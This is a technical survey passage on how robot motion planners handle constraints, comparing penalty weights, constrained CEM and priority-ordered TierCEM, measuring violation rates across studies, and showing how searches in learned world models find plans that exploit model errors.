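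Many engineers use quadratic penalties anyway, because the absolute-value penalty has a kink at the limit that causes trouble for solvers. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a driving controller because Ipopt solved the controller's optimization problems more reliably with them.

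### The exact-penalty theorem and its limits

A penalty is exact if it leaves the solution unchanged whenever a feasible plan exists. For MPC, the usual reference is Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, state the theorem for the convex quadratic programs that arise from linear models. Let $\lambda_i$ be the multiplier of constraint $g_i(z)\le 0$ at the optimum. If the problem is feasible and

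$$w>\max_i \lambda_i$$

then minimizing $J(z)+w\sum_i\max(0,\,g_i(z))$ gives the same plan as minimizing $J(z)$ under hard constraints.

The multipliers change with the robot's state and its target. If the task cost in the example is $(x-a)^2$, the multiplier is $2(a-1)$, which is 2 for a target at 2 and 20 for a target at 11. A planner that keeps the weight at 2 after the target moves to 11 chooses $x=10$ and exceeds the limit by 9.

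Nobody knows the multipliers before solving the problem. Wu and Braatz describe a method by Kerrigan and Maciejowski that computes a sufficient weight in advance by solving a series of linear programs. The method needs a bounded set of states that the system might visit, and Wu and Braatz consider it complicated. They suggest tuning the weight by hand, like any other weight in the cost function, but this gives up the guarantee. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows with an example that a large linear penalty can do harm, so an extremely high weight is not a safe default either.

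Wu and Braatz also point out that using a single weight for all constraints can produce a plan that respects the state limits but requires more than the motors can deliver. They therefore give each constraint its own weight, with larger weights for the motor limits.

The theorem also describes the optimum, which an approximate planner may never reach. In Cederberg and colleagues' example, where one function $f(x)$ is both cost and constraint, the penalized objective is $(1+w)f(x)$ wherever the constraint fails. Changing $w$ rescales the objective there without moving its local minima, so a local search can get stuck at the same infeasible point whether $w$ is 1 or a million. A sampling planner has a similar problem if all its samples receive the same fixed penalty, because the weight then cancels out.

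For some constraints, no single weight works across tasks, even with perfect optimization. Suppose a robot may take a short route through a crowd on at most 30% of its trips. The short route saves 5 minutes on one task and 8 on another. For both tasks, the best permitted policy is to take it on a random 30% of trips. Now suppose a penalty, measured in minutes, replaces the limit. With a penalty of 5 minutes, always taking the short route scores as well as the 30% policy on the first task and strictly better on the second. With any other penalty, the 30% policy is no longer optimal for the first task. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that a single penalty function that reproduces a shared constraint for two different tasks does not always exist. Their result applies to limits on an average over many runs,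 not to rules that every plan must obey.

### Ranking by violation first

Sampling planners can do without penalty weights by changing how they select the elites. The constrained cross-entropy method, which Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, works as follows in each round:

1. Draw a set of samples and compute the task score and the constraint violation of each.
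2. Sort the samples by violation and take the best $k$ as elites.
3. If all $k$ are feasible, replace them with the $k$ feasible samples that have the best task scores.
4. Refit the sampling distribution to the elites.

With 1,200 samples and 24 elites, the planner does not use the task score until 24 samples are feasible, and after that a good task score cannot make up for a violation. When every sample is unsafe, the method still selects those that violate the constraint least. A fixed penalty could not separate these samples, because it would change all their scores by the same amount.

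Wen and Topcu used constrained CEM to sample the parameters of neural-network policies rather than action sequences, and tested it on a simulated robot that had to find a goal region with short-range sensors. Starting from policies that broke the constraint, the method found feasible policies in all four experiments. In one experiment, at least half of the robot's runs had to reach the goal without entering a forbidden region. For comparison, Wen and Topcu also trained policies with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and a fixed penalty weight of 100. These policies either broke the constraint or satisfied it by a wide margin, and the feasible ones scored lower on the task than the policy from constrained CEM. Wen and Topcu had picked that weight to produce a variety of outcomes, so a better-tuned weight might have done better.

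The method provably converges under certain conditions, but it may converge to a local optimum. It combines all constraints into one measure of violation, so a designer cannot specify which one to relax if the constraints conflict.

### TierCEM

*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins et al., October 2026) presented TierCEM, a version of CEM that takes a ranked list of constraints. It measures each constraint by a margin that is positive when the plan satisfies it. In each round, TierCEM discards the samples that break the top constraint, then those that break the next one, and so on down the list. If every remaining sample breaks the constraint being checked, it picks those that violate that constraint least. If some samples satisfy every constraint, it picks those with the largest margin on the lowest-ranked constraint.

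Progress on the task can be one of the constraints. Suppose a disc blocks a lane, and a planner has these four samples and keeps one elite:

| Sample | Task progress | Obstacle margin | Lane margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Tight detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Straight through | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If the order is task, obstacle, lane, the task test removes "stay put" and the obstacle test removes "straight through". Both detours leave the lane, so TierCEM picks the tight one because it violates the lane constraint less. If the order is task, lane, obstacle, TierCEM drives straight through the disc, and if the task comes last, it stays put.

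A planner that adds up progress and both margins, with the same weight on each margin, never takes a detour here. It drives through the disc if the weight is below about 1.7 and does not move if the weight is higher.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-dimensional navigation task. To reach its goal, a vehicle had to leave the lane or cross a forbidden disc, but it could stop at any time. Each planner drew 1,200 samples per round for 10 rounds, looked 8 steps ahead and executed 4 actions before replanning. The table gives the number of runs out of 20, each with a different random seed.

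| Planner | Reached goal | Hit obstacle | Left lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Shared weight 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Shared weight 2 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Shared weight 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Obstacle weight 0.5, lane weight 0.35 | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| Obstacle weight 0.5, lane weight 0.02 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Constrained CEM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TierCEM: task, obstacle, lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |
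| TierCEM: task, lane, obstacle | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At every shared weight tested from 0.05 to 2, the vehicle hit the obstacle in all 20 runs. Raising the weight over that range mostly made it leave the lane as well. At a weight of 5, it usually stalled, and it still hit the obstacle in three runs.

Separate weights did much better. Lowering only the lane weight from 0.5 to 0.35 reduced the obstacle hits from 20 to 0. But swapping the two weights to protect the lane instead failed in all 20 runs. Only the most unequal setting, 25 to 1, protected the preferred constraint in every run, whichever constraint that was. Well-chosen weights can therefore match TierCEM, but the ratio needed depends on which constraint they are meant to protect.

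The weighted planners averaged each margin over the plan and rescaled the averages across the samples. They used neither of the penalties from the one-variable example, so these figures do not test the exact-penalty theorem. With averaging, clearance at one step can offset a violation at another. For example, margins of 1, 1, 1 and −0.5 average 0.625, which is positive even though the plan enters the obstacle.

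TierCEM needs tuning too, although it has no constraint weights. With a sampling variance of 0.75 instead of 1, it reached the goal in only two of five runs when the obstacle ranked above the lane, and in none when the lane ranked higher. At the lower variance, it hit the obstacle in four of five runs when it executed all eight planned actions before replanning. In other layouts, it hit the obstacle in two of ten runs with two overlapping discs, and reached the goal in only two of ten with a narrower lane.

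### Push-T with exact states and with a learned model

Push-T is a simulated task in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues added a lane the tool had to stay in and a disc it had to avoid, and ran each planner 20 times. In one version, the planner used the simulator's exact states. In the other, it used DINO-WM, a learned world model that predicts visual features of future camera images. Small neural networks then used these features to estimate the block's distance from its target and the probability that the tool was breaking each constraint.

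Each cell gives the result with exact states, followed by the result with DINO-WM. Violations are percentages of executed steps.

| Planner | Final error of the block (pixels) | Obstacle violations (%) | Lane violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM: task, obstacle, lane | 20.6 / 58.0 | 0.5 / 10.4 | 64.8 / 66.4 |
| TierCEM: task, lane, obstacle | 22.3 / 45.3 | 44.0 / 54.3 | 10.3 / 3.2 |
| Constrained CEM | 21.3 / 105.1 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 1.6 |
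| Shared weight 0.5 | 17.3 / 21.6 | 19.5 / 34.8 | 15.3 / 19.9 |
| Obstacle weight 0.5, lane weight 0.02 | 15.0 / 46.5 | 1.2 / 12.0 | 71.7 / 79.2 |
| Obstacle weight 0.02, lane weight 0.5 | 18.1 / 14.9 | 29.9 / 47.4 | 11.7 / 26.4 |

With exact states, constrained CEM satisfied both constraints almost all the time and moved the block about as close to its target as the other planners did. The two constraints were therefore compatible with the task, and the violations by the shared-weight planner and TierCEM were avoidable. TierCEM left the lane in 65% of steps because it relaxes a constraint whenever none of its current samples satisfies all the constraints. This can happen because the constraints really conflict or because the search missed the plans that would have satisfied them.

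When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the target farther away, constrained CEM's error rose from 21 pixels to 56 and then 88. TierCEM's errors for the two farther targets were 16 and 31 pixels, because it left the lane to keep making progress. The experiment does not show whether any plan could still have satisfied both constraints for those targets.

Obstacle violations under TierCEM's order of task, obstacle, lane rose from 0.5% of steps with exact states to 10.4% with DINO-WM. Some of this increase may come from a weaker search rather than the learned model, because the planners drew 1,200 samples with exact states but apparently only 300 with DINO-WM. With a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points across the 20 runs, TierCEM's 10.4% is also barely distinguishable from the 12.0% of the planner with a high obstacle weight, which brought the block closer to its target.

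Constrained CEM almost never broke a constraint in either version, but with DINO-WM it left the block 105 pixels from its target. The smaller number of samples probably contributed, since Roldan Sanchez and colleagues report that constrained CEM often fails to find plans that complete the task with only 300 samples.

A simpler test ran TierCEM five times in each condition to separate errors in the constraint estimates from errors in the motion model. When noise corrupted the distances to the constraints, the vehicle stayed safe but stopped far short of its goal. The same happened with a constraint network trained on only half of the workspace. When the constraint measurements were exact but the motion model got the vehicle's speed wrong by 80%, the vehicle reached the goal but broke constraints in three of the five runs. With DINO-WM, adversarial plans, which succeed only in the model's prediction,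 may also cause violations.

In another Push-T variant with DINO-WM, the tool could complete the task while avoiding an obstacle and staying inside a workspace boundary. Over 100 episodes, TierCEM still violated the obstacle constraint in 9.6% of steps and the boundary constraint in 20.9%. The rates were 8.7% and 20.4% for constrained CEM, and 12.0% and 41.0% for plain CEM, which ignored both constraints. Reversing the priority order or treating both constraints as equally important barely changed the results, so ranking the constraints did not help when they did not conflict. A detector that rejected predictions unlike the training data lowered TierCEM's obstacle violation rate to 7.6%.

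### Stall, trade or relax in order

If a planner finds no plan that completes the task and satisfies every constraint, it can stop, trade off the constraints according to their weights, or drop the least important one.

Stopping is attractive for a robot that can stand still safely, because it breaks no constraint and a person can see that something is wrong. But it leaves the task unfinished, sometimes needlessly, because the search missed a feasible plan. A moving vehicle may also be unable to stop in time. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested a vehicle with momentum that could brake at 1.2 units per step squared. Its top constraint was to avoid an obstacle 1.6 units ahead. It avoided the obstacle from a speed of 1.4, where it needed 0.82 units to stop, but entered it from a speed of 2, where it needed 1.67.

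Weights let the planner account for the size of each violation. Most people would accept a car crossing a lane marking by 5 cm to gain a metre of clearance from a cyclist. The result also depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose one constraint requires $x\le 1$ and another requires $x\ge 3$, and both penalties are large enough that the task cost hardly matters. Quadratic penalties with equal weights give $x=2$, which violates both constraints by 1. With absolute-value penalties, the constraint with the larger weight holds exactly and the other is violated by 2. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) study absolute-value penalties as the weight grows. The solution tends to the constrained optimum if the problem is feasible and to a point with the smallest total violation if it is not.

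Minimizing the total penalty may not respect the designer's priorities. If each centimetre of clearance from an obstacle requires going 50 cm further outside the lane, the obstacle's weight must be more than 50 times the lane's to prioritize the obstacle, and the required ratio can change with every scene. In *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001) doubt that anyone can hand-pick weights that produce the intended order from every starting state.

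A strict order makes the planner's choice predictable, and engineers can specify it without comparing metres with seconds. Commercial process controllers used a crude version in the 1990s, dropping the lowest-priority constraints when a problem became infeasible. For linear models, Kerrigan and Maciejowski enforce priorities by solving a sequence of convex problems in *Designing model predictive controllers with prioritised constraints and objectives*. Vada and colleagues compute weights in advance, so they need only one extra linear program at each step. They prove that suitable weights exist for the whole set of states from which relaxing constraints can restore feasibility. With a suitable order and no disturbances, all the relaxed constraints hold again after a finite number of steps. Nonlinear models lack this shortcut, and a strict order usually requires several nonlinear solves per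 control period, which is why Hajieghrary and colleagues used weights.

A strict order also sets no limit on how much lower-priority violations can grow to reduce a higher-priority one. In an example from Vada and colleagues, which lists violations from the highest priority to the lowest, the planner must prefer $(0.10,\ 0.01,\ 10000)$ to $(0.10,\ 0.011,\ 0)$, accepting a violation of 10,000 in the third constraint to reduce the second violation by 0.001. Tolerances can prevent such choices, but the designer then has to decide which violations are small enough to neglect, which is again a judgement about relative size.

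For safety, the task's rank in the priority order matters most. Both of TierCEM's main orders rank task progress above obstacle avoidance, so if every sample that made progress hit the obstacle, the planner would choose a collision over standing still. Ranking obstacle avoidance first, the task second and lane keeping third would let a robot leave its lane to get past an obstacle, and stop if it found no way around. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues do not report an experiment with that order.

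## How often violations occur and how the rates are measured

The planner SCvx failed to find a solution to about 15% of solvable parking problems, real-time iteration diverged and missed its target in 12 of 100 robot-arm scenarios, and plain MPPI collided in 50 of 100 simulated drives. Only the last of these is a violation rate. Rates depend heavily on the test scene, so the same planner can do almost perfectly in one study and very badly in another.

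### What each rate counts

Researchers use four main measures:

- *Failed solves per solve:* the share of searches that return no acceptable plan.
- *Violating steps per step:* the share of time steps at which the robot breaks a constraint.
- *Violating runs per run:* the share of runs with at least one violating step.
- *Depth of violation:* how far the robot goes past the limit, for example 3 cm into an obstacle.

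None of these rates determines the others. Suppose a robot makes 100 runs of 200 steps each and breaks a constraint at 20 of the 20,000 steps, which is a step rate of 0.1%. Then 20% of the runs contain a violation if those steps fall in 20 different runs, but only 1% do if they all fall in one run. A run rate is also hard to interpret without the run length, because longer runs give the robot more chances to break a constraint.

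Step rates depend on which steps go into the denominator. Hajieghrary and colleagues divide by all steps, including those where a rule does not apply. If the stop-sign rule applied in only 2% of steps, a car that broke it in half of those steps would still score 99% for compliance.

Papers also define "success" differently. In *COSMIK-MPPI*, a trial succeeds if the robot arm completes it without a collision. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) also requires the vehicle to reach its goal within 20 seconds. A robot that never moved among fixed obstacles could therefore score 100% under the first definition but would score 0% under the second. In the second study's cluttered scene, DualGuard MPPI had no collisions but succeeded in only 91% of episodes because it timed out in the rest.

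### What a clean record of 100 runs allows

If a planner's true collision rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no collision in $n$ independent runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A planner that collides in 3% of runs has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a collision. After $n$ runs with no collisions, the usual 95% upper bound on the true collision rate is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly $3/n$. Zero collisions in 100 runs are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and it takes 1,000 collision-free runs to lower the bound to about 0.3%.

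One collision in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.7%, so a planner with one collision is hard to distinguish from a planner with none. If two equally safe planners have one collision between them, either is equally likely to have had it.

The formula assumes independent runs that resemble the conditions of interest. Thirty laps past the same pillars give much less information about other courses than 30 different courses would. A safety proof, such as the one for DualGuard's filter, can justify more confidence than the run count alone, but only under the conditions it assumes.

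### A failed solve every 17 seconds

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their driving controller in 150 simulated scenes built from recorded traffic, each lasting about 19 seconds. The controller plans 3 seconds ahead and replans ten times per second. It treats limits on acceleration, steering and speed as hard constraints. Quadratic penalties in four priority tiers enforce the soft constraints, which cover collision avoidance, road edges and traffic rules.

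Ipopt ran 28,131 times over the whole evaluation. The median solve took 28 milliseconds, but 1% took more than a second and the slowest took 5.7 seconds. In 163 cases, or 0.58%, Ipopt failed or its result exceeded the error tolerance, and the car braked gently instead of following a new plan. At ten solves per second, the evaluation corresponds to 47 minutes of driving, so the car braked for this reason about once every 17 seconds.

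A failed solve does not by itself violate a constraint. After one, the car brakes for a tenth of a second and the controller searches again from the new state. Braking at 2 m/s² for that long lowers the speed by only 0.2 m/s, so a passenger might not notice if the next solve succeeds.

Failures are dangerous when several occur in a row. Consecutive planning problems are almost identical, so a solver that fails on a scene once will often fail again a tenth of a second later. If the 163 failures had been independent, two in a row would be expected only about once in the whole evaluation. If they had come in blocks of 20, they would have affected only about eight scenes, but the car in each would have gone two seconds without a new plan. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² covers 26 m in that time.

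Hajieghrary and colleagues do not report how the 163 failures were distributed, but they do report that slow solves were concentrated in hard scenes, where the car's path differed most from the recorded human driver's. The controller's largest losses on safety and traffic rules, which involved leaving the road surface and speeding, also occurred in these scenes. These losses averaged zero in the half of the scenes where the car stayed closest to the human's path.

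A successful solve can also violate constraints, because the controller can relax the soft ones. It relaxed its collision constraint on 2.5% of steps and its road-edge constraint on 4.9%, both far more often than the solver failed. The collision constraint keeps the centres of the car and other road users 3 m apart, so relaxing it does not necessarily mean contact.

A separate program scored the driving itself. It flagged the car for coming too close to another vehicle, with corners within about 60 cm of each other, on 1.5% of steps. The rate for recorded human drivers was 2.0%, but this comparison somewhat favours the controller because a replayed human cannot react to the simulated traffic. The controller crossed onto non-drivable surfaces on 2.9% of steps, which the humans almost never did.

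A shorter time limit can leave many more solves unfinished while barely changing the average violation rate. The main evaluation had no limit, so the simulation waited for the solver, which real traffic would not do. In a second run with a limit of 90 milliseconds, 11.9% of solves reached the limit and returned an unfinished plan. The slowest still took 104 milliseconds, because Ipopt checks the elapsed time only between iterations. With a limit of 30 milliseconds, tested on 40 scenes, 55% of solves ended early, but average compliance with the safety and traffic rules was only 0.14 percentage points below that of the human drivers.

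However, averages can hide rare, severe errors. In a run with 1,102 interrupted solves, the first planned state differed from the vehicle model's prediction by a median of less than 1 mm, but by 15.5 m in the worst case. The controller therefore keeps only the planned action and uses the model to recompute the resulting state.

### Centimetres of overlap on a real robot

*Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* (Gao, Messerer and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of how deep the violations were on a real wheeled robot. The planner represents walls as a cloud of points and the robot as a polygon with rounded padding. Every point of the robot must clear every point of the cloud, so the problem is "semi-infinite", meaning that it has infinitely many constraints on a finite number of variables. At each iteration, the planner finds the closest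 obstacle points and solves an ordinary problem with only those.

The study compared nominal and robust versions of the controller. The nominal version plans as if its model and position estimate were exact. The robust version estimates how far errors could carry the robot and keeps that much extra distance.

Gao and colleagues simulated 540 planning problems on four maps. After five iterations, about 92% of the nominal plans overlapped obstacles by no more than 1 mm. At that tolerance the other 8% count as violations, and a stricter tolerance might add more. On the real robot, they capped the nominal controller at six iterations and the robust one at five. They expect early stopping to do less harm there, because each search starts from the previous plan.

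Some searches did not converge, for at least two reasons. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the robot's padding to 30 cm without widening the corridors, more searches failed, especially for the robust controller. They attribute this to a lack of space for the robot and its safety margin, so many of these cases probably had no robustly safe plan. Searches also failed more often when the planner could consider only a few obstacle points at each time step. The corridors had not changed, so these failures came from the solver's settings. A single "non-converged" percentage would combine cases where no safe plan existed with cases where the solver failed to find one that did.

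The real robot drove through an L-shaped and an S-shaped corridor at up to 1.6 m/s, replanning 20 times per second. At every solve, Gao and colleagues recorded the distance from the robot's modelled outline to the nearest obstacle point, collecting over four minutes of data for each controller. Both controllers had some negative distances, meaning that the outline overlapped an obstacle point, but the robust controller had fewer and shallower overlaps. They describe the driving as collision-free, so the overlaps presumably came from small discrepancies between the modelled outline, the measured points and the real objects.

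The robust controller provides incomplete protection because it approximates the effect of errors with a linear model, ignores uncertainty when it picks the closest obstacle points, and uses slack on its collision constraints.

A third controller did not account for the delay and overshoot in the robot's response to speed commands. It did slightly worse than the nominal controller at low speed and much worse at high speed, with overlaps of more than 8 cm. These violations came from model error, so a more thorough search would not have prevented them.

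The measured depth of a violation also depends on how finely researchers check the path. Gao and colleagues simulated a robot arm placing a car seat through a car door. When they checked complete planned motions on a time grid ten times finer than the planner's, they found overlaps of up to 48 mm. For a version of the planner that replanned every tenth of a second, they report a worst overlap of 2.2 mm, but they checked only at those replanning times.

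They also compared their controllers on the real robot with the standard controllers MPPI, DWB (which samples velocities) and TEB (which optimizes a path with quadratic penalties). Each controller had five attempts at each corridor width. The standard controllers mostly got through wide corridors but failed in narrower ones, while Gao and colleagues' controllers passed consistently. Five passes out of five are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45%, though the contrast with planners that repeatedly fail is harder to attribute to chance. A failed attempt may also mean that the robot stopped safely, so these counts are not collision rates.

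### One collision in 100 runs, or fifty

Plain MPPI collided in 1 of 100 flights in *MP-MPPI* and in 50 to 89 of 100 drives in the benchmark by Borquez and colleagues. Two other studies had no collisions. *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a simulated point mass among 14 obstacles. In *Model Predictive Path Integral Control for Agile Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024), Minařík, Pěnička and colleagues flew a simulated drone 30 times around each of two obstacle courses.

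| Study | Obstacles | Samples | Role of plain MPPI | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MP-MPPI*, drone | 300 in 20 × 100 m | 1,024 | Baseline with the new method's settings | 1 in 100 runs |
| Borquez and colleagues, car | 40 in 10 × 10 m | 1,000 / 250 / 60 | Baseline | 50 / 69 / 89 in 100 runs |
| *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control*, point mass | 14 in 20 × 20 units | 131,072 | Baseline | 0 in 100 runs |
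| Minařík and colleagues, drone | Two fixed courses | 896 | Main method | 0 in 60 laps |

Neither the number of samples nor the length of the runs explains the gap between the first two rows. The drone had 1,024 samples, and the car collided in half its runs with 1,000 samples. The drone's runs lasted only 5 seconds but covered 48 m on average, so it had one collision in 4.8 km. The car could drive at most 40 m in its 20-second runs, so it had at least one collision per 80 m.

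Obstacle density explains part of the gap. The drone's field had one pillar per 6.7 m², and the car's had one obstacle per 2.5 m².

The drone could also slow down, while the car drove at a constant 2 m/s and could only steer. The drone's maximum thrust was about three times its weight. Once tilted backward, it could stop from 10 m/s in roughly 2 m, and its 1.5-second horizon covered 15 m at that speed. It could therefore detect a pillar in its plan long before a collision became unavoidable. The benefit of the early penalty suggests that the car often detected obstacles too late.

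The penalties also differed. The drone's penalty was $10^9$ for each time step inside a pillar, with a temperature of $10^4$, so a colliding sample had practically no weight if any other sample was collision-free. The car's penalty was 10,000 per step, though the timing of the penalty seems to have mattered more than its size. Borquez and colleagues' quadrotor, with a weak penalty and a horizon of only 0.3 seconds, did even worse than the car.

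Tuning probably favoured the drone. The new method in *MP-MPPI* adds 27 standard manoeuvres to plain MPPI's random samples, so its developers had good reason to get plain MPPI working first. They based plain MPPI's settings on those of Minařík and colleagues. Other studies use plain MPPI mainly to show the problem that a new method solves. *BR-MPPI* (2025) deliberately ran it on different robots without retuning it for each one. Plain MPPI detoured around a narrow space that the new method went through, but with 20,000 samples it took paths similar to the new method's.

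In a harder test, even the well-tuned drone controller, plain MPPI, hit a wall that suddenly appeared 5 m ahead when the drone was flying at about 10 m/s. Its random changes were too small to turn the current plan into an escape. Similarly, in *COSMIK-MPPI*, every controller succeeded in all trials of the three easiest scenarios. But plain MPPI broke the collision constraint when a long box made the target unreachable, although stopping short would have been safe.

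Speed affects failure rates even when researchers test their own methods. In *Geometric Model Predictive Path Integral for Agile UAV Control* (2025), a simulated drone crossed a forest with one tree per 25 m² without failure at up to 11 m/s, but at higher speeds it failed where the trees were closer together. *AERO-MPPI* (2025) reports that all the planners it compared had high success rates at low speed, and that its own planner's rate stayed above 80% at high speed.

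Violation rates vary just as widely among gradient-based planners. In *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral*, a baseline SQP planner collided in 71% of episodes in a cluttered scene, which the paper attributes to local optima.

Predictions of pedestrians' movements can matter as much as the planner's search. In *Future-Oriented Navigation*, Zhang, Hess and colleagues (2025) used the same MPC design with three versions of a neural network that predicted where pedestrians would go. In a simulated hospital, the robot reached its goal on time and without a collision in 18, 19 or 90 of 100 runs, depending on the version. Several methods did poorly in a warehouse scene where a pedestrian abruptly changed direction in front of the robot. When the simulated pedestrians also tried to avoid the robot, every method compared avoided all collisions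 in the same scene.

### Competitions and field data

Little has been published about how often deployed planners violate constraints. Most of the rates above come from simulation, and the tests on real robots lasted only minutes. Minařík and colleagues flew their drone outdoors but ran their repeated obstacle tests in simulation.

Competitions let outsiders compare systems on the same courses. Since 2022, teams in the BARN Challenge have competed to drive a robot through tightly spaced obstacles, first in simulation and then with real hardware. The competition's web page, *ICRA 2026 BARN Challenge* (2026), states that mobile robots still collide or get stuck in many scenarios. But a competition tests the whole system, including sensing, mapping and control, so a collision does not show whether the planner missed a safe plan. The courses are also deliberately difficult, so the results are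 a poor estimate of failure rates in an ordinary warehouse.

Showing that a violation rate is low requires a long record. If a robot drives for $T$ hours without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about $3/T$ violations per hour. Four minutes without a violation are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 45 per hour, and ruling out a rate above one per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours without a violation. A fleet of 100 robots would log 3,000 hours in 30 hours of operation, so large operators may well have the data that the literature lacks.

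## Searching for plans in a learned model

Most of the planners measured so far search with equations of motion that engineers wrote. When a neural network trained on data replaces those equations, a longer search can make the plan worse. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low because the plan is good or because the model's prediction is wrong.

### Why the search finds the model's errors

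Suppose two plans would each cost 10 if the robot executed them, and the model predicts 9 for one and 12 for the other. The planner picks the first, whose cost the model underestimates. With more plans of equal true cost, it picks the one whose cost the model underestimates most.

Write the predicted cost of plan $i$ as

$$\hat c_i=c_i+e_i$$

where $c_i$ is the true cost and $e_i$ the model's error. Let the errors be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the model is right on average. If the planner chooses among 10 plans of equal true cost, the chosen plan costs on average 1.5 more than predicted. With 100 plans the shortfall is 2.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. The model is the same in each case, but a larger search finds larger errors.

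True costs usually differ as well. If they have variance $v$ among the candidates and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, then on average only the fraction

$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}$$

of a difference in predicted cost is real. Early in a search the candidates differ widely. With $v=9$ and $\sigma^2=1$, 90% of a predicted difference is real. Later the candidates are nearly equally good, and with $v=0.5$ the figure is 33%, so the planner ranks them mostly by the model's errors. (Similar plans also tend to have similar errors, which slows this decline.)

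In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues also note that optimization tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A low average error on held-out data gives little protection, because those data come from recorded behaviour, while the planner proposes whatever action sequence scores best, even if it is unlike anything recorded.

### A detector that misses 2% of unsafe plans

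The same selection weakens a learned guardrail. Suppose a planner near a hazard has 1,000 candidate plans, of which 900 are unsafe. The guardrail passes all 100 safe plans and 18 (2%) of the unsafe ones. About 15% of the plans that pass are then unsafe, although the guardrail classified 98.2% of the candidates correctly.

The planner then picks the plan with the best task score. If safe and unsafe plans had the same distribution of scores, it would pick an unsafe plan 15% of the time. But unsafe plans are often shortcuts. If all scores are normally distributed with the same spread and unsafe plans score one standard deviation better on average, the chance rises to about 68%. If every shortcut beats every safe plan, the planner will pick one of the 18.

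A higher penalty weight does not help, because the 18 missed plans receive no penalty. To keep the chance that any of the 900 gets through below 5%, the detector could miss only about one unsafe plan in 17,500. Repeated rounds of CEM can let more unsafe plans through. Networks tend to make similar errors on similar inputs, so new samples drawn around a missed shortcut are likely to be missed too.

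### More rounds, fewer goals reached

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often a longer search ends in a worse plan. The tests used released world models that encode camera images as lists of numbers. The planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal. In the main tests, it used the model DINO-WM for Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. It used another model, LeWM, for the similar TwoRoom task and for Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube.

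Both models predict one state for every block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. The standard CEM planner samples 300 plans per round, keeps 30 elites and returns the mean after 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the current mean after every round, each time from the starting state. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails to when executed. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems that its final plan fails, out of those that the plan from at least one round solved.

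On Wall, CEM's plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. The decline was smaller on Cube, from 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom, from 80% to 77%. The adversarial rates were 52% on Wall, 16% on Cube and 7% on TwoRoom.

The rate on Wall is partly due to chance successes in single rounds. CEM solved 122 of the problems in at least one round but no more than about 83 in any single round, so many plans switched back and forth between success and failure. The fall from 56% to 39%, about 25 problems, depends little on this chance variation.

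Tian and colleagues also compared the predicted and true costs of 50 candidates from the same round. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost reflected a difference in true cost at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20, so from then on CEM selected mostly for model error.

### Plans that look normal to the model

If adversarial plans led to strange predictions, a planner could reject them. Tian and colleagues tested whether scores based on this idea could separate later failures from later successes on the problems that CEM had solved at some point. They report the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

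The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example reached 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. These scores fail because the search has already made the predicted outcome resemble the goal, which is an ordinary image. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real frame.

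The actions were slightly more informative on Wall, where some exceeded the range in the training data. Clipping every action to that range lowered the adversarial rate there from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of actions were out of range, the rate stayed at 16%. The remaining adversarial plans combined normal actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues traced the high rate on Wall to a fault in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates and predicted that each action would change the agent's position by half the true amount. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large, although the model's error on held-out data looked normal.

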